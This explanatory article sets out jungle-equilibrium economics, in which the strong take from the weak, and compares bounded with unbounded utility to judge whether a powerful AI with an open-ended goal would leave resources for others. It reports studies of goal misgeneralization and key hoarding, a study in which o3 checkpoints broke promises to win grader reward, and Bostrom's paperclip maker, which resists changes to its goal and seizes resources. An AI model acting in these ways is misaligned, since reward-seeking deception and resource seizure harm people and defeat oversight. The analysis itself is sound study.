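# Unbounded reward functions and who gets what when the strong can take from the weak

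## What are power-based allocation and unbounded reward?

Under power-based allocation, a stronger agent can take what a weaker one holds, and the weaker one has no property right to prevent it. An agent is anything that a model treats as making choices, whether a person, a firm or a computer program. Engineers train AI systems with scoring rules called reward functions, and a reward is unbounded if the score has no upper limit. The first idea comes from economic theory and the second from machine learning. Both are part of a worry that an advanced AI system, stronger than everyone else and pursuing an open-ended goal, would leave nothing for anyone else.

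### Exchange and coercion

In the standard economic model of exchange, each agent starts with an endowment, a stock of goods that it owns, and trades some of it only for something it likes better. Who ends up with what depends on what the agents want and what they owned at the start. *Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2007) keeps the agents' wants and the total stock of goods but replaces the endowments with a power relation, a ranking of agents in which each can take anything that those ranked below it hold.

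Suppose Ana and Ben live in a place with two houses, one on a hill and one by a river. Each house has room for one person, and both of them prefer the hill, where Ben lives now. If Ben owns his house, he stays, because Ana has nothing to offer that he would accept. *A jungle*, by Osborne and Rubinstein, describes a society in which nobody owns a house, and a person can take a weaker person's house by presenting herself to the occupant. There, if Ana is stronger, she moves to the hill and Ben goes to the river. If Ben is stronger, he stays.

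In *No Prices No Games!*, Richter and Rubinstein (2024) distinguish holding assets from owning them. An individual in the jungle holds assets but doesn't own them, because no legal system protects those assets. No fight is needed, since the weaker party can see who would win and gives way. Strength doesn't have to be physical. Piccione and Rubinstein mention persuasion and seniority, which in some offices decides who gets the better parking place.

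Now suppose Ana prefers the river. Ben then keeps the hill despite her strength, whether or not he owns it. What agents want matters under coercion, as it does under exchange, because a strong agent takes only what it has a use for.

The jungle model does not explain how the strong became strong, just as the theory of exchange does not explain how people came by their endowments. Richter and Rubinstein do not recommend the jungle, but because of this parallel they think our approval of a market outcome should depend on whether we approve of the holdings with which people entered the market.

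### Preferences, utility and equilibrium

A preference is an agent's ranking of possible outcomes, as when Ana prefers the hill to the river. In this literature, an agent "wants" something if it ranks the outcome with that thing above the outcome without it. The word doesn't imply that the agent has feelings, so economists can apply it to a firm or a program.

A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Ana's might assign 2 to the hill, 1 to the river and 0 to no house. As long as outcomes are certain, only the order of the numbers matters. Changing the hill's number from 2 to 200 would keep the same ranking, and Ana would make the same choices.

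The size of the numbers starts to matter when outcomes are uncertain, because it then reflects the agent's attitude to risk. Expected utility is the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. On the first set of numbers, an even chance of the hill or no house has an expected utility of 1, so an agent that maximises expected utility is indifferent between this gamble and the certainty of the river. On the second set, the gamble's expected utility is 100 and the river's is still 1, so the agent takes the gamble.

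An equilibrium is a state that no agent is both willing and able to change. Under coercion, the relevant equilibrium is the jungle equilibrium, an allocation in which no agent can get something it prefers by taking from a weaker agent or from what nobody holds. If Ana is stronger than Ben and both prefer the hill, then in equilibrium Ana is on the hill and Ben is by the river.

An allocation is Pareto efficient if nobody can become better off without someone else becoming worse off. The allocation in which Ana has the house on the hill is Pareto efficient because Ben could gain only at her expense. The standard is weak and does not measure fairness. An allocation in which one agent holds everything is also Pareto efficient if that agent would be worse off giving up any of it.

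An equilibrium can be inefficient, as an example from Richter and Rubinstein shows. The stronger of two people lives in the first of two houses and is indifferent between them, while the weaker prefers the first. This is an equilibrium because the weaker person cannot take the first house and the stronger has no reason to move. It is inefficient because a swap would help the weaker person without making the stronger one worse off.

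### Reward functions and what trained systems pursue

A reward function is what an AI system is trained or set to maximise. In reinforcement learning, a method in which a system improves by trial and error, the function takes a situation, an action and the resulting situation, and returns a number. In the video game CoinRun, for example, reaching the coin earns 10 and everything else earns 0. Training adjusts the system so that it tends to earn more reward.

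Developers write some reward functions by hand and produce others with machine learning. According to *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy), both kinds are rarely perfect, partly because they mix what people want for its own sake with what they think is a good way to get it.

Much of the theory treats the reward function as something close to the system's utility function, but training by reward can produce a system that scores well while pursuing something else. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014), a philosopher's book on the prospect of machines far more capable than people, describes a different procedure, in which a programmer looks for a utility function that captures some human value, such as happiness, and gives it to an AI as its final goal.

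Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated this with CoinRun. During training, they always put the coin at the right end of the level. When they later moved it to random places, the agent still dodged obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. It had learned to go right, although it had been rewarded for getting the coin. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, so the outcome depended on details of the training and not only on the reward function.

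Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues bears more directly on taking resources. An agent in a maze earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. The researchers then tested the agent with twice as many keys as chests. It routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys could earn it nothing. Someone who knew only the reward function would have predicted that the agent would stop collecting keys once it had enough for the chests.

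Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, reserves the term "reward optimizer" for an agent that reliably chooses reward without the completed task over the completed task without reward. An agent can earn a lot of reward without being a reward optimizer. It is hard to tell whether a system is pursuing the reward itself, because a system that aims to complete the task and one that aims for a high score behave identically whenever the score is accurate.

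Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run without safety training, then trained two copies of each version further on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader (the automated process that scores a model's output) that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

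A version from late in the run broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded completion, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Højmark and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking, which they treat as varying in degree across settings. Their evidence for this trend comes from one model's training run, and the trend was stronger on some tasks than on others.

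These experiments show that a trained system may pursue its reward or something that was only correlated with reward during training, and that the reward function alone is not enough to tell which. Giving an AI a utility function with no upper limit in an economic model is therefore an assumption about what the trained system pursues, and its reward function is only indirect evidence for that assumption.

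### Three meanings of "bounded"

Even once we know what an agent wants, "bounded" and "unbounded" are ambiguous. They can describe how much the agent can consume, how much of a resource it wants, or the values its utility can take. Here *x* is the amount of some resource and *u*(*x*) is the utility of having it.

An agent has a finite capacity to consume if there is a limit to what it can use. Economists represent this limit with a consumption set, the bundles of goods that the agent is able to consume. If someone can eat ten loaves a week and can't store or sell any extra, their consumption set stops at ten. Piccione and Rubinstein build their model on limits of this sort. Their agents always prefer more of every good, but can consume only what their consumption sets allow. Piccione and Rubinstein note that the limit could also be read as a limit on the possessions an agent can protect,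 though they warn that this reading would undermine their results on efficiency.

A satiation point is an amount beyond which more of the resource does not make the agent better off. This limit comes from the agent's preferences, not from how much it can use. An agent with *u*(*x*) = min(*x*, 10) gains from each unit up to the tenth and from none after it. In an example from Richter and Rubinstein, every agent can eat a whole pie but has a favourite share. An agent whose favourite share is a third prefers a third to a half. Preferences for which more is always better are called non-satiated.

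A utility function has an upper limit if utility never exceeds some fixed number. For example, if *u*(*x*) = *x*/(1 + *x*), one unit gives a utility of 0.5, nine units give 0.9 and ninety-nine give 0.99. Utility keeps rising but never reaches 1, so it is bounded even though the preferences are non-satiated, meaning that more is always preferred. Unbounded utility or unbounded reward, in the strict sense, has no upper limit, as with *u*(*x*) = *x*.

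These last two functions rank guaranteed amounts the same way, since both put more above less, but they can rank gambles differently. For example, each agent might have to choose between nine guaranteed units and an even chance of ninety-nine units or nothing. The agent with *u*(*x*) = *x* gambles, because the gamble has an expected utility of 49.5 and the guaranteed units have a utility of 9. For the agent with the bounded scale, those values are 0.495 and 0.9, so it takes the nine units.

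One kind of limit can be present without another. The function min(*x*, 10) has both a satiation point and a ceiling, while *x*/(1 + *x*) has a ceiling but no satiation point. The function *u*(*x*) = *x* has neither, but an agent with that function and room for only ten units still cannot use an eleventh.

People often confuse limits on capacity, desire and reward. An agent that stops taking because it has filled its capacity looks the same as one that has had enough. The vocabulary adds to the confusion. Within a few pages, Piccione and Rubinstein write of a finite capacity to consume, concede that a "bounded desire for wealth" would be implausible, and remark that bounded consumption sets "exhibit a satiation point". Each statement makes sense in context, but "bounded" applies to desire in one and consumption in another, so a reader can easily mix up the two limits. "Unbounded reward" can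 mislead in a similar way, since it refers to a scale of numbers but sounds like a description of an appetite.

### The paperclip maker

The standard example of an open-ended goal comes from Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), which describes a superintelligence, an intellect vastly better than the best human minds in practically every field, whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would resist any attempt to change that goal and would turn first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. In Bostrom's 2014 book, the AI starts out managing production in a factory. Paperclips stand for any goal of this form. "It could be anything," Bostrom said in an interview for Salon's *Our weird robot apocalypse* (2014). His paper *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) had already argued that how intelligent an agent is places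 almost no restriction on what it ultimately wants.

The paperclip maker causes harm because it needs materials that other people are using and has the power to take them, even though its goal has nothing to do with domination. The economist Joshua Gans noticed that the strongest agent in the jungle is in the same situation, and he restated Bostrom's story in those terms in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018). Economic theory can then be used to address whether the strongest agent takes everything and whether that depends on what it wants.

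## How is everything divided when the strong can take from the weak?

In Piccione and Rubinstein's jungle model, goods are divided as if the agents queued in order of strength and each took the bundle it liked best from what was left. The strongest agent therefore gets its favourite bundle of all the goods. How much is left for the others depends on how much the strongest can consume, which Piccione and Rubinstein assume is limited.

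### Choosing houses in order of strength

Houses are the simplest case. There are as many houses as people, each person can occupy only one, and nobody is indifferent between two houses. Suppose Ana is stronger than Ben, who is stronger than Cleo. One house is on a hill, one is by a river and one is in the woods. All three like the hill best. Ben's second choice is the woods and Cleo's is the river. If they choose in order of strength, Ana takes the hill, Ben takes the woods and Cleo gets the river.

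Economists call this procedure serial dictatorship, because each person in turn decides alone what to take from what remains. It is a way to calculate the jungle equilibrium, and nobody in the jungle has to organise the turns. Richter and Rubinstein describe a disorderly process that reaches the same allocation. Everyone starts out homeless. At each stage, every homeless person goes to the house they like best among those that are empty or occupied by someone weaker. The strongest person at each house gets it, and the others, including any occupant who has lost the house, are homeless at the next stage. The strongest homeless person at each stage gets a house that nobody can later take from them, so with *n* people the process ends after at most *n* stages. In the example it takes two stages. All three go to the hill and Ana gets it, and then Ben and Cleo go to different houses.

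The result is an equilibrium because nobody prefers a weaker person's house to their own. Ben would rather live in Ana's house on the hill, but he can't evict her, and he likes his own house in the woods better than Cleo's by the river.

There is no other equilibrium. Suppose there were two, and consider the strongest person who has a different house in each. Everyone stronger has the same house in both, so in the equilibrium where this person has the house they like less, the house they like more must belong to someone weaker. The stronger person would take it, so that allocation is not an equilibrium.

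Efficiency follows in much the same way. If a reshuffle left nobody worse off, the strongest person who moved would have to get a house that a weaker person had held, and would have to like it better, since nobody is indifferent between houses. But the stronger person could already have taken that house, so no such reshuffle is possible.

Conversely, every efficient assignment of houses is the jungle equilibrium for some order of strength. In any efficient assignment, at least one person has their favourite house. Otherwise, each person could point to whoever holds the house they like best, the pointing would form a loop, and everyone in the loop would gain by swapping. Ranking a person who has their favourite house first, setting both aside, and repeating with those who are left gives the order of strength. Markets can also produce every efficient assignment, given suitable starting endowments,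 so someone who knows only what people like and where they live can't tell whether force or trade produced the assignment.

Piccione and Rubinstein use an example to show an even closer similarity between the jungle and the market. A chief holds all the houses and cares only about gold, while some merchants have gold and care only about houses. In a market, the richest merchant gets the house he likes best, the next richest gets his favorite of those left, and so on. The jungle gives each merchant the same house if the richer merchants are also the stronger ones and the chief is weakest of all.

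When the strong can take from the weak, a person who moves up the order of strength can't end up worse off, because they choose earlier and from more houses. Richter and Rubinstein point out that in a market, someone who starts with a house they like better can end up worse off if that house is less attractive to the people they want to trade with.

The example also limits each person to one house. If Ana could hold all three and valued each extra one, Ben and Cleo would be homeless.

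### Goods that can be divided

The general model has *N* agents and *K* goods, such as grain or oil, that can be divided into any amounts. A bundle lists an amount of each good. The total stock is a fixed bundle, *w* = (*w*₁, …, *w*ₖ), that contains some of every good.

Each agent *i* ranks all possible bundles of goods. More of any good always makes a bundle better, and small changes in a bundle never make its ranking jump. Each agent's consumption set, *X*ⁱ, is bounded and includes its own edge, so the agent can reach the limit of what it can consume. If an agent can consume two bundles, it can also consume any mixture of them, and it can consume any bundle smaller than one in the set.

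The last part of the model is the power relation. Of any two agents, exactly one is stronger. If agent 1 is stronger than agent 2 and agent 2 is stronger than agent 3, then agent 1 is stronger than agent 3. The agents can therefore be ranked by strength, and they all know the ranking.

An allocation is a list *z* = (*z*⁰, *z*¹, …, *z*ᴺ), where *z*ⁱ is what agent *i* holds and *z*⁰ is a pile of goods that nobody holds. It is feasible if each agent's bundle lies in its consumption set and all the bundles, with the pile, add up to *w*. A feasible allocation is a jungle equilibrium if there are no agents *i* and *j*, with *i* stronger than *j*, and no bundle *y* in *X*ⁱ that agent *i* prefers to *z*ⁱ and that satisfies

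*y* ≤ *z*ⁱ + *z*ʲ or *y* ≤ *z*ⁱ + *z*⁰.

The first condition covers taking from one weaker agent, and the second covers taking from the pile. The inequality signs are there because an agent near its limit may have to discard something to make room.

This definition lets an agent consider only one victim at a time, so she can miss gains that require taking from several. Suppose Ana has room for two objects and holds two apples, while Ben has a lamp and Cleo has a flask of oil. Ana prefers the lamp and oil to two apples, but she prefers two apples to one apple with either the lamp or the oil. Robbing only Ben or only Cleo doesn't help her, so she keeps the apples. If Ben and Cleo each have room for one object and would rather have an apple, all three would be better off if Ana's apples were swapped for the lamp and the oil. Richter and Rubinstein call an allocation that survives only single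 takings a weak jungle equilibrium. In a strong one, no agent can gain even by taking from all weaker agents and the pile at once.

### Why an equilibrium exists and when it is unique

To show that an equilibrium exists, Piccione and Rubinstein construct the strongest-first allocation. The strongest agent gets its best bundle among those it can consume and the total stock can supply. A best bundle exists because the set of options is bounded and includes its edge, and the agent's ranking has no jumps. The next strongest agent then gets its best bundle from what is left, and so on in order of strength. Whatever nobody takes becomes the pile. Each agent now has the best bundle it could assemble from everything that stronger agents don't hold, so it can't do better by robbing one weaker agent.

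The lamp example shows that other equilibria are possible, but they don't exist in what Piccione and Rubinstein call a smooth jungle. There, neither the agents' utility functions nor the edges of their consumption sets have kinks. A mixture of two equally good bundles is always better than either, and every good takes up some of an agent's capacity.

Their proof shows that in a smooth jungle an agent that can gain by robbing several others can also gain by robbing one. If the agent has room to spare, it simply takes a little more of some good from whoever has it. If it is at its limit, it has to give something up. Let *a*ₖ be the utility that it gains from a little more of good *k*, per unit, and let *b*ₖ be the capacity that a unit of *k* takes up. A move that raises the agent's utility without exceeding its capacity must increase some good *k* that gives more utility for the capacity it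 takes up than some good *l* that the move decreases:

*a*ₖ / *b*ₖ > *a*ₗ / *b*ₗ.

The agent can therefore give up a little of *l* for a little of *k*. Since only *k* increases, the agent needs to take from only one victim, or from the pile if it contains *k*.

In any equilibrium of a smooth jungle, each agent therefore has its best bundle out of everything that stronger agents don't hold. Because agents prefer mixtures, there is only one such bundle. This fixes the strongest agent's holding, which fixes what is left for the second agent, and so on, so the strongest-first allocation is the only equilibrium. Smoothness is needed only because the definition lets an agent take from just one weaker agent at a time. Richter and Rubinstein prove that the strong version of the equilibrium is unique without smoothness.

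The proof that the equilibrium is efficient works up the ranking from weaker to stronger agents. Suppose a different allocation would leave someone better off and nobody worse off. Any agent whose bundle changes already had the single best bundle available to it in equilibrium, so a new bundle that is at least as good must contain more of some good than stronger agents had left. At least one stronger agent must therefore have a different bundle too. Repeating this argument eventually reaches the strongest agent. But that agent already had its single best bundle from the entire stock, so any change would make it worse off, which contradicts the assumption.

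This result requires each agent to have a unique best bundle. Otherwise, a strong agent's indifference can make an equilibrium inefficient, as in the earlier example of two people and two houses.

When goods are divisible, most of the efficient allocations cannot arise in the jungle. Suppose two agents share a cake that either could eat whole. Every division is efficient, since one agent can gain only if the other loses. But there are only two possible rankings by strength, and each gives one agent the whole cake. A planner could get a market to reach many different divisions by redistributing endowments, but could get only these two in the jungle by changing who is stronger. In general, there are finitely many rankings and usually infinitely many efficient allocations.

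### A worked example

Piccione and Rubinstein work through a case with two agents and three goods. The total stock is (1, 5/2, 2), which is 5½ units in all. Each agent can consume at most 3 units in total, in any combination, and both have the same utility function:

*u*(*x*) = 3*x*₁ + 2√(3 + *x*₂) + 2√(3 + *x*₃).

A unit of good 1 adds 3 to utility. Goods 2 and 3 add less than 0.6 per unit, and the gain from each shrinks as the agent gets more of it. The stronger agent therefore takes the only unit of good 1 and has room for 2 more units. Goods 2 and 3 enter its utility in the same way, so it does best to take equal amounts of them. It ends up with (1, 1, 1) and a utility of 11. That leaves (0, 3/2, 1) for the weaker agent, which takes all of it and still has room for half a unit.

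The example shows that market prices can't always support the jungle's outcome. Suppose each agent owns its jungle bundle and can trade. The stronger agent is content with equal amounts of goods 2 and 3 only if they have the same price. But at equal prices, the weaker agent would want to exchange some of its good 2 for good 3, because it has more of good 2. So no set of prices would lead both agents to keep their bundles.

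Prices can bring the allocation as close as one likes to the jungle's. If good 1 keeps a price of 1 while the other two prices shrink towards zero in a suitable ratio, the weaker agent's purchases approach the bundle it has in the jungle. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that such a sequence of prices exists for any smooth jungle. As the sequence progresses, the goods that stronger agents use up become infinitely expensive compared with those that weaker agents use up, so in the limit each agent is infinitely wealthier than the next strongest.

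The cap of 3 units determines how much the weaker agent gets. The next table changes the stronger agent's cap and nothing else.

| Most the stronger agent can consume | Stronger agent takes | Weaker agent gets | Left in the pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units | (1, 1/2, 1/2) | (0, 3/2, 3/2) | (0, 1/2, 0) |
| 3 units | (1, 1, 1) | (0, 3/2, 1) | nothing |
| 4 units | (1, 3/2, 3/2) | (0, 1, 1/2) | nothing |
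| 5 units | (1, 2, 2) | (0, 1/2, 0) | nothing |
| 5½ units or more, or no cap | (1, 5/2, 2) | (0, 0, 0) | nothing |

If more is always better and no cap prevents the strongest agent from consuming the whole stock, that agent takes everything. Everyone else gets nothing, so the second strongest of a hundred agents is no better off than the weakest.

This happens even when the stronger agent's capacity is finite, since 5½ units is enough. The gain can also be small. Going from 3 units to 5½ raises the agent's utility only from 11 to about 12.2, but taking has no downside in this model, so any gain is enough reason to take.

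### Is the limit on consumption reasonable?

Piccione and Rubinstein concede that without bounds the equilibrium would be uninteresting, because the strongest agent would get everything. They defend the bounds by arguing that people can physically consume only so much, so a model with bounds is no less realistic than one without them. They agree that a bounded desire for wealth is implausible, but they think economists shouldn't model the desire for ever more wealth in the same way as the desire to satisfy basic needs. People want great wealth for influence over how society distributes things, for display or for status. Both the jungle model and standard market models leave out those motives.

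The first step works for meals and beds, but a limit on consumption helps the weak only if it is smaller than the supply. Someone who can drink a few litres of water a day leaves plenty for others at a lake but may leave nothing at a failing well. Whether the weak get anything therefore depends on how the total capacity of everyone stronger compares with the total stock, not just on whether capacities are finite.

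People can also keep things that they have no capacity to consume. The model rules this out, because a feasible allocation gives each agent only a bundle inside its consumption set. A strong agent therefore can't store grain it will never eat. If it could, and if it liked having more, its limited capacity to consume would not protect weaker agents.

The second step is sound as a point about modelling. Status depends on what other people have, whereas each agent in the jungle cares only about its own bundle, so a theory of status would need different preferences. But people can still have a motive that the model leaves out. Since Piccione and Rubinstein grant that the desire for wealth has no plausible bound, their result describes what a strong agent leaves behind when it is acting on its basic needs, not when it wants to be rich.

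Neither step covers an agent that wants goods to use as material. A builder who wants to put up as many towers as possible has a use for every tonne of steel, even if he doesn't personally consume any of it or care what other people think. Bostrom's paperclip maker is another example. For such agents, any limit has to come from how much material they can process, which could be a very large amount.

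### The bound as a limit on protection

Piccione and Rubinstein also interpret the consumption set as what an agent can protect. Under this interpretation, the strongest agent could use more goods than it has but couldn't keep them. This avoids the awkward claim that strong agents have no use for more goods. It also removes the guarantee of efficiency, because efficiency depends on which alternatives are possible.

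In the worked example, suppose the stronger agent, which holds (1, 1, 1), gives the weaker one 0.1 units of good 3 and receives 0.103 units of good 2. Both gain slightly, because the weaker agent has relatively little of good 3 and values it more, while the stronger agent gets back more than it gave. The stronger agent now has 3.003 units in total. If it is physically unable to consume more than 3, this trade is impossible and the original allocation is efficient. If it can consume the extra 0.003 units but can't defend them, the trade is possible and the original allocation is inefficient.

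The difference is clearer for goods that nobody holds. In the first row of the table, half a unit of good 2 is left in the pile because both agents are at their limits. This half unit is wasted if both agents could have consumed it but neither could guard it, and not if neither could consume any more.

Houba and Luttens (2025), in *Equilibrium in the Jungle Edgeworth Box*, reach a similar conclusion from a model in which the stronger of two agents can impose some allocations at will, while property rights secure the others. Taking generally leads to an inefficient allocation, from which both agents could gain by trading, so it determines the final allocation only in special cases.

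This reading also fits poorly with the rest of the model. By assumption, nobody can take anything from the strongest agent, so it is unclear whom that agent would need to guard against. A limit on protection makes sense only if weaker agents can sometimes take things from stronger ones, for example by stealing what the strong can't watch. The ranking would then no longer settle every encounter, which contradicts the model's definition of power. In his own closing remarks to the article, Piccione suggests another version, in which the sets restrict how much an agent can seize from others. He expects this too would generally undermine efficiency.

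### What the model leaves out

Piccione and Rubinstein leave the sources of strength unexplained, and they also let agents use strength without suffering any losses and don't allow coalitions. They defend these omissions too by comparison with the standard theory of exchange, which ignores the costs of trading and of enforcing property rights and has no coalitions either. That is a good defense when the aim is to compare the two models. The omissions matter more for predicting how much a strong agent would take, since losses from fighting or an alliance of weaker agents could stop it well before it reached its limit. Later models add losses from conflict, coalitions and trade.

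The ranking is also a strong assumption. In *Pareto-minimality in the jungle*, Crettez (2020) allows agents to be equally powerful and finds that equilibria still exist but may be neither unique nor efficient. Richter and Rubinstein mention that power could also run in a circle. Suppose a contest goes to whoever is superior in two out of agility, speed and strength. The first agent might beat the second on agility and speed, the second might beat the third on speed and strength, and the third might beat the first on strength and agility. Nobody is then the strongest, so there is no order in which to choose.

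An agent's strength might also depend on which house is in dispute, as a person may be better at defending their own home than at evicting others from theirs. Richter and Rubinstein show that an equilibrium still exists when each house has its own ranking of agents by strength, although there may be more than one.

There may be no equilibrium if people care about who lives where. In one example, three houses stand in a circle, and a stronger person can force a weaker one to swap. The strongest person wants to live immediately clockwise of the second strongest, and the second strongest wants to live immediately clockwise of the strongest. Only one of them can have their wish at a time, and the weakest person always occupies the house that the dissatisfied one wants. Taking that house makes the other one dissatisfied, who then forces the weakest to swap again, so the swapping never stops.

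The results so far assume a fixed stock of goods. Piccione and Rubinstein extend the model to production by replacing the total stock *w* with a set *Y* of bundles that the economy can produce. To upset an equilibrium, an agent must now propose a new plan for producing and distributing goods that changes only its own share and one weaker agent's. The earlier results still hold if the economy can always produce more of one good by producing less of any single other good. This condition is met, for example, if every good requires the same input, such as labour, and more of the input always yields more output. It can fail when goods depend on different inputs.

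The extension does not address some hard questions. Firms have no clear role where nobody owns anything. If labour counts as one of the goods, an agent's plan may reassign the work of people stronger than itself, as long as they still receive the same goods. Piccione adds that a strong agent may produce what it wants wastefully, because if several combinations of inputs would satisfy it equally well, it has no reason to pick the one that leaves the most for others. He thinks production makes inefficiency more common than it is when the goods already exist.

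The model also doesn't explain why a weak agent would produce anything that a stronger one could take. In separate remarks at the end of the article, Rubinstein accepts that markets give people a reason to produce, but replies that the jungle gives them a reason to become stronger, which is useful to a society that has to defend itself or wants to seize resources from others. He calls the article a rhetorical exercise. When he lectures on it, he asks the audience to imagine the first class of an economics course at the "University of the Jungle", so that they notice what ordinary economics courses take for granted about markets.

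## Which kind of limit leaves something for the weak?

When outcomes are certain, a weaker agent gets something only if everyone stronger has had enough, or has run out of room, before the supply runs out. An upper limit on the strongest agent's utility isn't enough to leave anything for the weak. If that utility keeps rising towards a ceiling, the agent always prefers more to less. The ceiling can change its choices between gambles, but when outcomes are certain it takes everything, just as it would if its utility were unbounded.

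### Ten units and three agents

Suppose there are ten units of grain and three agents with identical preferences, who take in order of strength. Each agent has room for all ten units, so capacity doesn't limit how much it can take. Assume for now that each agent takes only grain that would make it better off.

Let *X* be the supply of grain and *k* the strongest agent's satiation point. The strongest agent takes the smaller of *X* and *k*, because it stops when it has had enough or the grain runs out. If it has no satiation point, it takes all of *X*. The next agent then does the same with whatever remains.

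| Utility of *x* units | Upper limit on utility | Satiation point | Strongest gets | Second gets | Weakest gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | none | none | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| log(1 + *x*) | none | none | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 − e^(−*x*) | 1 | none | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| min(*x*, 4) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| min(*x*, 12) | 12 | 12 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The last three functions all have an upper limit, but only one of them leaves anything for the other agents. With 1 − e^(−*x*), the tenth unit raises the strongest agent's utility from about 0.99988 to 0.99995, while the same unit would raise the utility of an agent with no grain from 0 to about 0.63. Dividing the grain equally would maximize the three agents' total utility, at about 2.89, compared with about 1 when the strongest agent takes everything. But the strongest agent in the jungle doesn't consider the total, and takes the tenth unit because it prefers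 ten units to nine.

### Why the range of utility makes no difference

When outcomes are certain, only the order of the utilities matters, as with Ana's choice of house. *Models in Microeconomic Theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2023) gives the example of a woman choosing a seat in a cinema with 2,000 seats. She wants to sit as far back as possible and, within a row, as far to the left as possible. Her least preferred seat has a utility of 1, the next has a utility of 2, and so on up to 2,000. She would choose the same seat if we divided all these numbers by 2,000, so that they fell between 0 and 1, or squared them, so that the highest was four million.

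In general, let *T* be any strictly increasing function, so a larger input always gives a larger output, and let *v*(*x*) = *T*(*u*(*x*)). Then *v*(*x*) is greater than *v*(*y*) exactly when *u*(*x*) is greater than *u*(*y*), so the best available option under *u* is also the best under *v*. For example, *T*(*u*) = *u*/(1 + *u*) turns the unbounded function *x* into the bounded function *x*/(1 + *x*). Squashing an agent's reward this way to make the agent less greedy doesn't change which outcome it prefers when outcomes are certain.

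Cutting off the reward, unlike squashing it, creates a satiation point. If a designer replaces every value above 4 with 4, the agent gains nothing from a fifth unit. Rounding can create a satiation point by accident. A computer that stores numbers to about 16 significant digits rounds 1 − e^(−40) to 1, so a program that scores x units as 1 − e^(−x) would give 40 and 50 units the same score. With only ten units to divide, no agent would reach that point, so the rounding wouldn't help anyone.

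The supply also limits how much the range of a function can matter. When there are only ten units, even an agent with *u*(*x*) = *x* can't get a utility above 10. Whether its utility would keep rising forever if there were more units doesn't affect how it ranks the amounts that exist.

An unbounded utility function doesn't guarantee that an agent takes everything. Suppose a builder cares only about the number of finished towers, and each tower requires four tonnes of steel. Its utility from towers has no upper limit. But with ten tonnes available, it can finish only two towers, and the last two tonnes are no use to it. With only three tonnes, it can't finish any towers, so none of the steel is useful to it.

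The strongest agent takes everything if its preferences are non-satiated over the whole supply and it has room for all of it. This is true whatever numbers represent its preferences.

### How small the limit has to be

Like a cap on capacity, a satiation point helps weaker agents only if it is small relative to the supply. In the table, where the supply is 10, an agent with a satiation point of 12 behaves exactly like one that is never satiated. If the supply rose to 15, the same three agents would get 12, 3 and 0. If it fell to 4, even a satiation point of 4 would leave nothing for the weaker agents.

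Weaker agents also have to wait until everyone stronger is satisfied. Let the agents' satiation points be *k*₁, *k*₂ and so on, in order of strength. Agent *i* gets the smaller of *k*ᵢ and

*X* − (*k*₁ + … + *k*ᵢ₋₁),

or nothing if that difference is negative. Richter and Rubinstein derive this result for a pie in which each agent has a favourite share. Add up the favourite shares, starting with the strongest agent, until the total exceeds the whole pie. The agent whose share takes the total over the limit gets the leftovers, all the stronger agents get their favourite shares, and all the weaker ones get nothing. With ten units of grain and satiation points of 4, the running totals are 4, 8 and 12, so the third agent gets the remaining 2 units.

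A fourth agent would get nothing. With a thousand such agents, the same three would eat and leave nothing for the other 997. Each agent wants only four units, but satisfying everyone would take 4,000. Modest wants can therefore add up to a shortage that falls entirely on the weakest.

A single insatiable agent leaves nothing for anyone weaker. Suppose there are 10 units, and the strongest agent is satisfied with 4 but the second strongest always wants more. The second takes the other 6 and the third gets nothing. If the strongest were satisfied with less, the second would take what it left, and the third would still get nothing.

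Restraint by the strongest agent can also help some weaker agents but not others. In the original case, if the strongest agent's satiation point fell from 4 to 1, the allocation would change from 4, 4 and 2 to 1, 4 and 4, with one unit left over. The second agent would gain nothing because it already had all it wanted.

A limit on capacity would also give an allocation of 4, 4 and 2 if each agent always wanted more but had room for only four units. Given more storage space, these agents would take more, while agents who were satisfied with four units would not need to.

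### Goods that are useful only in combination

So far, how much an agent wants one good hasn't depended on how much it has of another. But a left shoe is of little use without a right one. Economists call preferences like this Leontief preferences and represent them with a utility function such as min(*x*₁, *x*₂), where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the numbers of left and right shoes. Someone with three left shoes and one right shoe has one usable pair, and more left shoes wouldn't help.

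*Pareto efficiency in the jungle* (Houba, Luttens and Weikard, 2017) examines how goods of this kind affect the jungle model. In its opening example, a strong agent has no shoes, one weaker agent has a left shoe and another has a right shoe. A single shoe is useless to the strong agent, so under Piccione and Rubinstein's one-victim definition the agent takes neither, and the allocation counts as an equilibrium.

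Splitting up what the strong want, such as by giving two weak agents one shoe each from a pair, protects the weak only because, under the definition, a strong agent considers one victim at a time. The strong agent has the power to take both shoes, and would do so if it considered both victims together.

Another of their examples shows that the weak may gain nothing even while the protection lasts. There is one unit of each of three goods, and two agents both need equal amounts of all three, so each has the utility function min(*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃). In one equilibrium, the stronger agent has (1, ½, ½), the weaker one has (0, ½, 0), and (0, 0, ½) is in the pile that nobody holds. The stronger agent can't gain by taking good 2 from the weaker one, because it would still be short of good 3, or by taking good 3 from the pile, because it would still be short of good 2. The weaker agent's utility is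 0 because its half unit of good 2 is useless without the other two goods.

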